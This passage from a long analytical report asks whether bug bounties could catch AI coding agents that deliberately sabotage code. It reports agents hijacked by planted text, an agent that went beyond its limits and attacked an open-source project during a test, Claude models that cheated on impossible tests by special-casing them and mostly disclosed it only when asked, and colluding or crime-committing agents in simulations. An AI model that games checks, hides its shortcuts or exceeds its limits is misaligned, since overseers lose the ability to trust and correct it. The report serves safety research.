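Someone who read only the finished software would see an honest repair and an unusual threshold that an accountant might have chosen for good reasons. The case is convincing because Palisade had a record of every command the agent ran.

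Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a scenario until it met the criteria, which is different from finding misbehaviour in real work. Palisade's rerun helps rule out flukes, but it can't correct for a scenario that someone has adjusted 50 times until the agent misbehaves. Palisade also didn't test variations of the instructions, though it published the submissions so that others could.

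Some of the winning scenarios strongly tempted the agent to misbehave. Two awards went to nearly identical number-guessing tasks, one with o3 and one with GPT-5. The instructions for both stated that the judges would read only the agent's own account of its method. In another winning scenario, the agent had to deal with a second AI system whose pleas and threats the entrant had scripted. These cases show what agents will do under pressure, but not how often they would sabotage an ordinary coding job.

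### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's bounties originally excluded AI misbehaviour. When the company started paying for security flaws in 2023, it told people to report safety problems through a separate form. Its reason, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

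On 25 March 2026 the company launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) includes leaks of its proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but the part closest to sabotage concerns its agents. Hunters can report:

- text from an attacker that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information, provided the hijack works at least half the time
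- forbidden actions that an agent takes on OpenAI's website at scale
- any other potentially harmful action by an agent, if the report shows plausible and material harm.

The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for them. OpenAI may also pay for problems outside its list, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

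SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the program's highest reward at launch was $7,500 and that it covers products including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws. It raised those rewards in November 2026, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A bounty hunter who could do either kind of work would have little financial reason to look for misbehaving agents.

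### Would sabotage qualify?

Suppose Codex deliberately leaves out a password check while working on a customer's payment service, and a bounty hunter finds the gap. She could report it to OpenAI as a harmful action by an agent, since anyone could use the gap to steal money.

The detailed rules make her case harder. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, and an attacker must be able to abuse it. It must also be consistently reproducible and have a clear remedy. But the flaw in this example is a missing check in the customer's software. Adding the check might take one line of code, but that wouldn't change whatever led Codex to leave it out. OpenAI also doesn't reward requests for general product improvements, and a report that Codex needs retraining could look like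 one.

Her chances would depend heavily on the cause. If a poisoned web page makes Codex leave out password checks in most attempts, the report fits the rule on hijacking. If Codex left them out once in several hundred jobs without outside prompting, she would have to persuade OpenAI that it wasn't a fluke. A report of inflated safety-test scores could fail even if she proved intent, because an attacker might have no way to exploit the scores.

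OpenAI wants to learn about faults that affect many users, while a customer wants to know what is wrong with its own code. If the customer relied on OpenAI's bounty, OpenAI might not pay hunters for finding the faults that the customer cares about.

### What other AI companies pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays more, but for something further from sabotage. It offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The jailbreak has to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter out harmful content, and extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Hunters have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and those accepted can test the model for free.

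That programme does not cover agents that sabotage code. Anthropic (2026) now directs people who find vulnerabilities in its own systems to a separate bug bounty, which had replaced its earlier disclosure programme by May 2026.

Google's AI bounty looks more promising. It pays up to $20,000 and prioritises rogue actions by Google's AI systems that clearly harm security, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hijacking is only one example of what can cause a rogue action, so a coding agent that planted a backdoor unprompted might also qualify. Google excludes hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

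Most AI companies have no stated policy on reports of AI misbehaviour. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, 40% ran a bounty, and 18% mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. Policies accepted hijacking through planted text much more often (71%) than jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%). A bounty hunter who found sabotage by a smaller company's agent might have no way to report it or get paid for it.

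Jailbreaks can still earn large rewards in private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. That is more than three times the top reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty at its launch. One likely reason is that such a jailbreak is easier to judge. The test is whether the model answers all ten questions, so OpenAI knew what it would be paying for when it set the reward. A report of sabotage is harder to judge, partly because people can disagree about whether the agent meant any harm.

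### The case for trials in 2023

The think tank Rethink Priorities argued in a 2023 report by Patrick Levermore that precise criteria would attract more skilled bounty hunters and let organisers offer larger prizes. It recommended that organisations try AI safety bounties, although the main precedent, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, had been disappointing. The contest offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models and drew 1,500 entries. One researcher thought OpenAI learned nothing new and valuable from the entries, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design.

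Levermore estimated that a trial would cost between $50,000 and $500,000, plus one to six months of a project manager's time. He described three versions:

| Type of trial | Who takes part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's judges choose the most useful reports | The public | $50,000 |
| Hunters test a company's private systems for a week | About 20 vetted people | $260,000 |
| An independent body pays for proof of dangerous abilities that earlier testers had missed | The public | $500,000 |

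He preferred the most expensive version. Its prizes would run from $1,000 to $1 million, though he expected nobody to win the largest ones. The estimates are rough and predate today's coding agents, but even the cheapest trial would have cost 13 times what Palisade later paid in prizes. That comparison excludes Palisade's staff time, and checking 295 submissions may well have cost more than the prizes.

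Levermore expected safety bounties to work less well than ordinary ones because companies can't usually fix an AI model as quickly as a software bug. He also doubted they would stay worthwhile as AI became more capable, since hunters who try to provoke dangerous behaviour might succeed outside a controlled environment. He therefore recommended reviewing the risk every year. The attack on a real open-source project during AISI's test shows that even professionals can lose control of such an exercise. Hunters who examine code an agent has already written avoid this danger because they don't need to provoke the agent.

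One suggestion in the report would suit the search for sabotage particularly well. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, proposed that hunters describe a problem they think they can demonstrate and agree on a reward with the organiser before doing the work. Someone who had noticed an odd delay, as Andres Freund did with XZ Utils, could then find out whether the organiser would pay for an investigation before spending weeks on it. But they would have to reveal their clue and trust the organiser not to follow it up without them.

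### When misbehaviour is rare

The forum post criticises how OpenAI's programme has worked. It says the programme started in July 2025, eight months before the public launch, and has paid only six rewards since then. The average payment in the latest three months was $250, the minimum, so every reward in that period must have been $250.

OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it judges them fairly. The most likely reason hunters found little, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Levermore had already wanted organisers to announce a disclosure policy before they received any reports, because he worried that a bounty could otherwise hide examples of dangerous behaviour that people would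 have posted online for free.

The post also objects to the rule that a hijack must work at least half the time. An attack that succeeds in only 1% of attempts but reaches a million agents still hijacks 10,000 of them. The post applies the 50% rule to the whole programme, whereas OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacking. For other problems, the rules quoted in the post allow a less reliable demonstration if the harm is serious and the hunter can show it wasn't a one-off.

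Even so, a general rule that misbehaviour must appear in half of runs would exclude some of the most worrying behaviour on record. In AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in only about a fifth of its runs.

OpenAI has good reasons to want reliable demonstrations, quite apart from the flood of bad reports that ordinary bounties already receive. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once is

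*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

The payer needs five runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs half the time, and 299 for one that occurs 1% of the time. After a fix, it would need about as many again to be reasonably confident that the behaviour had become rarer. That may be practical if each run takes a minute, but 299 runs as long as the Mythos 5 agent's 34-hour attempt to plant code would take more than 10,000 hours of agent time.

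A payer could ask the hunter to supply the runs, but the hunter would then have to pay for them and might earn nothing. The payer could also accept rarer behaviour when the possible harm is greater. A 1% chance that an agent plants a backdoor is probably worth 299 runs, but the same chance that it insults a customer hardly is.

A bounty for sabotage in finished code can avoid much of this difficulty. Even if an agent leaves out a password check only once in a million jobs, the code it wrote that time will let strangers in every time. The payer can therefore require the hunter to demonstrate the flaw reliably without having to make the agent plant it again, though this wouldn't prove that the agent did it on purpose.

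It is less clear that anyone would search finished code for sabotage. Palisade's entrants could change a scenario and try again when an agent behaved well, so persistence improved their chances. A bounty hunter reading finished code can't do that, and prizes as small as Palisade's wouldn't pay for many days of searching.

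## How could a payer confirm a claim, and who could see the code?

An ordinary bounty requires only proof that a flaw can be exploited. If the payer's rules cover only sabotage, the hunter must also show that the coding agent put the flaw there on purpose, and the finished code may not be enough to prove that. At most companies, she couldn't read the code in the first place.

### How often agents make honest mistakes

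AI systems make so many ordinary mistakes that a serious flaw is weak evidence of sabotage. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. It also cites a survey of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools. Of these, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, and the rates were highest for Python code. The two figures may differ because a test can concentrate on code that is easy to get wrong, while many published files do nothing risky.

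In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), an automatic scanner produced 853 warnings about 675 AI-written changes related to security. Many concerned database queries or system commands that the AI had put together unsafely. A scanner's warning isn't a confirmed flaw, but a bounty hunter with the same scanner could submit all 853.

One reason for these mistakes, according to an experiment at ETH Zurich, is that agents copy the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real software where there had once been a memory flaw, and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two versions of each project, with similar code elsewhere in the project safer in one than in the other. They then tested the agents' code with the input that had triggered the original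 flaw.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built properly and withstood the attack 91% of the time when the similar code was safer, but only 42% when that code was less safe. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points. Telling the agents to follow good security practice narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so a flaw isn't proof of sabotage even if the agent was clearly told to write secure code.

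When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in about 76% of cases. An agent's ability to recognise a flaw therefore doesn't show that it introduced the flaw deliberately, because these agents recognised flaws that they had apparently just copied. A payer can check whether the project contains a similar flaw, which would make an innocent explanation more likely. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because an agent that had sabotaged the code could give the same one.

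The payer may not know that an agent wrote the faulty lines. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that people and AI tools often take turns working on the same code, and that developers don't always record when they used AI.

### Why most claims of sabotage would be wrong

As an illustration, take 10,000 changes to a company's code, 10 of which contain sabotage. Reviewers catch half of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They make 5 true claims and about 500 false ones, so only about 1% of their 505 claims are right. In general,

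*share of claims that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × w)*

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the chance that reviewers flag a sabotaged change and *w* is the chance that they flag an honest one.

Most of these claims are wrong because sabotage is rare, not because the reviewers are especially bad. If half of the changes contained sabotage, as half of the codebases did in Auditing Sabotage Bench, 91% of their claims would be right. When only 10 changes in 10,000 contain sabotage, the reviewers would have to wrongly flag just one honest change in 2,000, instead of one in 20, for half of their claims to be right. If each claim takes two hours to check at $60 an hour, checking all 505 costs $60,600, or about $12,000 for each case of sabotage found.

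A second round of review would help. Suppose new reviewers accept 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. About 4 true claims and 25 false ones remain, so 14% of the remaining claims are true. After a third round with the same success rates, about 3 true claims and 1 false one remain, but the payer has missed 7 of the original 10 cases. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that an honest change that looks suspicious to one group is no more likely than any other honest change to look suspicious to the next.

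Real cases were even rarer when Anthropic searched its records for break-ins by Claude, finding one incident for every 2.3 million records that Claude reviewed. That search was still easier than hunting for sabotage, because its first scan looked for things like web addresses, which software can recognise without judging anyone's motives.

A false claim of sabotage can still describe a real flaw. If 100 of the 500 false claims concern serious honest mistakes, a payer who rewards every serious flaw has 105 valid reports, 5 of which are sabotage. At $1,000 per report, it pays $105,000, or $21,000 for each case of sabotage, and can also repair the 100 other flaws.

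### Should the reward depend on intent?

Apple already pays for serious flaws without asking bug hunters to prove intent. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets someone run any code on these servers with any permissions, and up to $50,000 for a mistake in the servers' setup that exposes data. Apple judges reports by their quality, the proof of what an attacker could exploit, and the effect on users.

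A rule like Apple's rewards hunters for flaws that they can demonstrate and that could do serious harm. It wouldn't cover inflated safety-test scores unless the company added them to its list. The larger weakness is that hunters have no reason to look for a subtle deliberate flaw when an easy accidental one pays the same. Even with the reports, the company still doesn't know whether it can trust its agent.

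The payer could therefore reward the flaw first, then add a bonus if the records of the agent's work suggest intent. Its staff would read the agent's instructions, its commands and any reasoning it wrote down after the first reward was paid. No company appears to have published such a rule, but investigators already use records in this way. After the attack on an open-source project during AISI's test, Anthropic and AISI both studied the agent's records and published separate reports on the same day.

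Records could help a lot even if they are far from perfect. Suppose the payer finds suspicious passages in the records of 60% of deliberate flaws and 2% of honest ones. Among the 105 flaws in the example, the payer would then flag 3 cases of sabotage and 2 honest mistakes. Nobody has measured these rates for sabotage in ordinary coding jobs, and an agent may leave no trace of its reasons. The payer would also have to keep the records for as long as it uses the code, since a hunter may find a flaw years later.

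The hunter can't see the records, so a bonus for finding deliberate flaws does little to guide her search, except to encourage her to choose code that an agent wrote. She also has to trust the payer, which holds all the evidence and saves money whenever it calls a flaw an accident.

An independent panel would reduce that conflict of interest. It could also consider claims that don't fit the published categories, such as a pattern of small errors that all favour the same result. But a panel may reward a persuasive report over a correct one, and hunters can't easily predict what it will accept.

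Even experts with good access can struggle to interpret what they see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined private evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later kept out of the published report had several plausible interpretations. An AI agent's motives are probably no easier to establish.

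Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on expert judgement that outsiders can't examine. A panel that announced only its verdicts would have the same problem, because hunters would never learn what counts as good evidence. Publishing the panel's reasons would help them, but would also reveal which signs it looks for.

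The payer could instead test the panel by mixing planted flaws and known honest mistakes into the real claims, then publish how often the panel told them apart. I would also pay the hunter promptly for the flaw itself and let the panel decide on the bonus after reading the records, so the hunter wouldn't have to wait for a verdict on the agent's motives to earn anything. The bonus should be fairly small, since a large one would give a dishonest insider more reason to make an agent look guilty.

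### Letting outsiders read private code

Anyone can read an open-source project, but AI companies keep private most of the code that trains, tests and monitors their models, where sabotage could do a lot of harm. They sometimes reveal code by accident. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that a published package of Claude Code contained the tool's full source, about 512,000 lines, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). The tool's lead developer had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to it. The leak let outsiders read a large body of agent-written code, but only for one product, and it didn't include the code that trains the models.

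The US Defense Department has let outsiders into sensitive systems. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran in spring 2016 with a budget of $150,000. More than 1,400 people applied, and they had to pass background checks to take part (Lemos, 2016, *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*). The department then contracted HackerOne to run bounties on public websites and Synack, which admits only highly vetted researchers, to run them on more sensitive internal systems.

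According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*, more than 2,000 researchers reported over 400 distinct vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's websites and internal systems. One of the highest earners was a 17-year-old who submitted 30 flaws in Air Force systems. The total of 400 combines bounties open to the public with those limited to vetted researchers, so we can't tell from it how many flaws the department missed by keeping most people out of its internal systems.

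A bounty can also cover source code, which outsiders would usually need to search for sabotage. Department of Defense guidance suggests including source code and deployment pipelines, the tools that turn code into running software, if the aim is to improve how a team develops code. After Hack the Pentagon, the department also planned to encourage its contractors to open their systems to testing, especially the department's source code. A company that buys agent-written software could demand the same of its suppliers. The department tells owners of its systems to expect a bounty to cost $250,000 to $800,000.

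Military personnel could take part in the invitation-only Hack the Army 3.0, but only civilians could earn rewards, according to ITPro's *US launches “Hack the Army 3.0” bug bounty program*. A similar rule would let a company's engineers report suspicious code without giving them a direct financial reason to plant any.

Apple opened Private Cloud Compute in stages, first to auditors and selected researchers and then to everyone. Anyone with a suitable Mac can run the server software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also lets people read the source code of some key components under a licence that limits its use.

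Apple keeps a public log of its software releases, and researchers can check that the log is consistent and download the program files for each release. Apple's servers also have to prove which software they are running, and the company pays up to $100,000 to anyone who can get around this check. A sabotage bounty would benefit from similar measures, because a hunter who finds nothing wrong with a copy of the code has learned little if the company's servers run something else.

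Apple designed this system for outsiders to check, which makes it easier to open than most private code. An AI company could probably do the same for the software that monitors its agents. It would be much less willing to show strangers its training code, because competitors could learn from it.

### What METR was allowed to see

Companies have shown METR some of the evidence that they withhold from everyone else. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had both the public and the unredacted drafts. METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents working inside the companies.

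In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Private access can therefore produce unwelcome findings that the public gets to read.

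But Jurkovic and colleagues read a report that Anthropic had written, so they could not have found a missing password check in the company's code. Their review is a better precedent for a panel that judges claims than for hunters who search the code.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

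Giving METR more access hasn't always given the public more information. In the November assessment of AI's effect on research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

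Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A hunter who lives on a company's rewards would fail that test. This is a good reason to have hunters search the code and someone else, paid a fixed fee, judge what they find.

### The risk from the readers

Each additional reader might find the sabotage, but might also leak the code or sell a flaw. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of finding any sabotage and a 1% chance of leaking what she reads. With 20 readers, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds the sabotage if it exists, and an 18% chance that at least one leaks. With 50 readers, those chances rise to more than 99% and almost 40%.

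The code can leak whether or not it contains sabotage. If there is only a 1% chance that it does, using the 20 readers gives the company a 0.9% chance of catching sabotage and an 18% chance of a leak. That is worthwhile only if undetected sabotage would harm the company at least about 20 times as much as a leak. Sabotage might well do that much harm in the code that trains a widely used model, but it wouldn't in most business software.

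The company can improve these odds by making readers work on its own machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and recording which files they open. If this cut each reader's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that any of 20 readers leaks would fall to 2%. Giving each reader only part of the code would also limit the damage from a leak, but she might miss a flaw that depends on how two parts work together.

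Hunters could also send in automated tools instead of reading the code themselves. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge searched code for days without human help, so a company could run such systems on an isolated machine and keep their findings to itself. The hunter would learn only whether she had earned a reward. She would have no findings to sell, but she couldn't follow up an odd result, and she would have to trust the company if it said her tool had found nothing.

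### Legal protection for hunters

Searching for flaws can look like breaking in. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, so many bounties include a safe harbour, in which the company authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne notes that a safe harbour doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so it wouldn't entitle a hunter to look at private code outside the agreed scope.

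AI companies have been slower to offer this protection for safety research. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for it in March 2024, and Stanford HAI has criticised leading companies for terms of service that prohibit outside safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for good-faith tests of AI systems.

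The protection is also limited to what the payer has the authority to permit. GitHub warns hunters that it can't make promises on behalf of anyone else. Suppose a hunter finds a backdoor in a payment service and follows it to another company's server. The payment service can't authorise her to enter that server, so its rules should let her stop there and still collect the reward, even if her proof is incomplete.

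The payer may also need to share the hunter's report, because a confirmed case of sabotage matters to the agent's developer and its other customers. GitHub's sensible rule is that it may give an affected company details that don't identify the hunter, but only after it tells her and gets a commitment from that company.

Confidentiality agreements discourage hunters from selling private code, but they could also stop a hunter from warning anyone if the payer wrongly dismisses her report. METR's terms suggest a compromise: the agreement could let her say publicly that she reported suspected sabotage and that the payer rejected her report, without describing the code. A payer might worry that even this would alarm its customers. But without such a right, outsiders couldn't tell whether a bounty had found no sabotage or the payer had hidden a discovery.

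## What changes when the attacker is an AI?

Bug bounties developed around human attackers. A person who knows of a flaw may prefer a legal payment to a risky crime, has a job or liberty to lose, and can write only a limited amount of code. None of this clearly applies to a coding agent. But one model writes code for thousands of customers, so a single confirmed find could expose far more sabotage than catching one person would.

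### Can a reward persuade an agent to confess?

Brokers and criminals also pay for flaws, but a bounty can persuade people to report them instead by offering enough money at no legal risk. A coding agent has no bank account, and it's unclear whether it would want money. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that some AIs with harmful aims might still accept a deal.

The argument concerns AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power and expect more capable successors to replace them. In rough terms, such an AI should accept payment when

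*chance that people keep their promise × value of the payment > chance that sabotage succeeds × value of success*

If an AI thinks people have a 50% chance of keeping their promise and sabotage has a 1% chance of success, it should accept any offer worth more than 2% of what success would bring. A small reward could be enough if the AI wants something modest, such as a donation to a cause. If it wants as much power as it can get, 2% could mean giving it an enormous amount of power. Redwood Research expects powerful AIs that want this to ignore the offer.

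The AI would also have good reasons to distrust the offer, because it can't enforce a contract in court and confessing gives away the secret it is selling. Redwood Research suggests that a foundation could hold the payment on the AI's behalf, and that people could pay much of what they owe years later, when better tools show whether the AI kept its side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that people can check and complete soon. Sabotaged code suits that approach because if an agent says where it left out a password check, an engineer can test the claim in minutes.

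So far this is only argument, and the experiments are small. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned, meaning their aims or behaviour conflicted with what people wanted. Stronger evidence would earn a larger share, and each model could say how the money should be spent. Finlinson and West asked each model five times.

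Only two Google models took up the offer, Gemini 2.5 Pro all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once. They reported familiar weaknesses, such as making up facts and producing biased text, but nothing resembling a secret plan. Finlinson and West accepted these as minor problems and split the money equally between the six reports, about $17 each. They also kept their promises, donating Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to an AI safety organisation and running the bias test that Gemini 2.0 Flash had requested, though the work cost more than the reward.

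One of the better objections to the scheme, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's own report, is that rewards could teach models to present whatever misbehaviour sounds most impressive. This would waste researchers' time and make them less likely to believe a real confession. AI-written bug reports have caused a similar problem for people who pay for them.

Later rounds produced even less. In July 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported misalignment, according to updates in *Xodarap's shortform*. In December, all ten models, asked five times each, said they were aligned. These answers are hard to interpret because the models may have been aligned, or a share of $100 may have been too little to get a misaligned model to confess.

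A better test would use models that researchers already know misbehave. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding proposal, proposes such a test, along with a version that offers no deal for comparison. The comparison is essential because a model that would have confessed anyway doesn't need a reward. A September 2026 post that links to Finlinson and West's experiment reports some success in its title, *Model organisms (sometimes) confess their misalignment when offered a deal*. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

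Payment also needs to depend on evidence. A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* notes that an admission alone won't convince sceptics, and suggests paying more for proof. But paying an agent for every flaw it confesses to would give it a reason to plant more, as a large bounty does for a dishonest engineer. Redwood Research's answer is to pay only AIs that really were scheming and can help, but this again requires proving intent, which is difficult.

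Asking the AI what it did may be worth trying first. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks that included a test no correct solution could pass, so any model that passed must have cheated. The models cheated 55 times in the main study, always by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they admitted it all 55 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which accounted for 52 of the cheats, had never mentioned it without being asked.

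A company could add that question to the end of every job at almost no cost. The result may not carry over to sabotage, though, because these models took a shortcut on a task they couldn't complete honestly and had no apparent reason to keep a secret. Ghosh's wording also encouraged them to disclose it by asking for anything the user should know.

### Does a higher chance of being caught deter an agent?

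Research on human crime finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A bounty should therefore discourage human saboteurs even if it rarely pays out, as long as they believe somebody is looking.

Ghosh tested something similar by adding one sentence to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 of the impossible tasks.

| What the added sentence said | Tasks on which the model cheated |
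|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Every warning reduced cheating, and the model did about as well as before on the ordinary versions of the tasks. But the most effective warning didn't mention anyone watching. The warnings may have worked by reminding the model that cheating was unwelcome rather than by suggesting that it might be caught, but Ghosh's data can't separate these explanations.

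In another test, Ghosh gave the model an extra tool and falsely told it that nobody recorded or reviewed what it did there. If the risk of detection had kept the model honest, it should have cheated more. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice and 24 with no notice, and it never used the extra tool to write a cheat. The experiment covered only one model and one type of cheating, and it was too small to rule out a moderate increase in cheating.

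Warnings had much less effect in an experiment on AI agents that make market decisions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling the agents someone would monitor their behaviour or their reasoning reduced collusion only slightly. In one version, where the instructions only hinted at collusion, warning an agent that someone would monitor its reasoning made collusion significantly worse. These agents' instructions encouraged misbehaviour, whereas Ghosh's model cheated unprompted. A warning may stop an agent from taking a casual shortcut but not override an aim it already has.

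Punishment looks even weaker. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of agents running xAI's Grok models. The agents could steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. After an agent was punished for a crime, the typical gap before its next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, whose instructions pushed it towards crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments.

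The other agents may have responded to the risk of being caught. The simulation proved 92% of reports when it could check them against a complete record of everyone's actions, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five paired runs, but that would happen by chance about one time in five. Two of the three researchers designed the record system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

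Crime in the simulation stopped completely only when the rules blocked harmful actions before they took effect. Companies can do some of this, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes software. But the simulation could block a punch because its rules defined what a punch was, and no company can write a rule that detects every harmful change to its code.

It isn't even obvious what an agent would lose by getting caught, since the copy that wrote the code usually stops running when the job ends. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs something to lose, by satisfying preferences that take few resources to satisfy as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. This is also untested as a defence against sabotage.

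A bounty might instead deter sabotage by putting pressure on the agent's developer. The developer could lose customers and damage its reputation if outsiders publicly proved that its model sabotages code, so it has a good reason to train and test the model more carefully. This doesn't depend on the model fearing anything, but payers would have to publish what hunters find.

### More code than people can read

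An experienced engineer can usually read most of what a colleague writes, but agents write too much code for that. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 1,700 hours, close to a full working year, to read the 512,000 lines of leaked Claude Code source once. That would cost around $102,000 at $60 an hour, and the agent would have changed much of the code by the time the reviewer finished.

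The growth in output matters as much as the total. Output per Anthropic engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If checking one engineer's work took a colleague five hours a week then, it would now take 40, assuming each line still needs as much attention. In response to this kind of pressure, *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that AI agents replace human inspection.

If sabotage is equally likely to be anywhere and hunters read 5% of the code, they have at most a 5% chance of finding the sabotage. The payer can improve their chances without having them read everything by pointing them to the parts that check passwords, move money or control the agent. To cover more of the code, hunters will have to use AI, as most already do.

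### One author, thousands of customers

The value of a bounty is usually limited to the flaw it finds. When ten engineers at ten companies each plant a backdoor, catching three of them gives no information about the other seven. But if one model with harmful aims plants all ten, the first confirmed case gives every company a reason to search its code.

Suppose a model writes code for 1,000 companies and sabotages ten of them, and that hunters at each company have a 30% chance of finding any sabotage there. The chance that they find at least one case is

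*1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 ≈ 97%*

This assumes that the chances of finding each of the ten flaws are independent. If the flaws closely resemble each other, hunters who miss one may miss them all, and the chance of finding at least one falls back towards 30%. A find would then be rarer but even more useful, because everyone would know what to search for.

There is good evidence that models repeat their unintentional mistakes. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes vulnerabilities as a systematic failure of AI-assisted programming and cites research in which models often left protective checks out of C programs. We can only guess whether deliberate flaws would follow a pattern, because nobody has a collection of them from real coding jobs to study.

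In software projects, one discovery already leads to wider searches. Stenberg writes in his posts on curl's vulnerabilities that as soon as the project announces fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the repairs. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 likewise prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

Customers could use this shared interest to fund a bigger reward. If 1,000 companies that use the same agent each promised $2,000, they could offer $2 million for the first confirmed case, the reward at which a hunter's $5,000 search broke even in the earlier example. After the first find, the chance of sabotage elsewhere would be much higher, so smaller rewards might be enough.

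The benefit is smaller if a misleading web page caused the sabotage. The company that pays for the find also has to tell the other companies, and it may be reluctant to admit that its product contained a backdoor.

### What AI scanners found in curl

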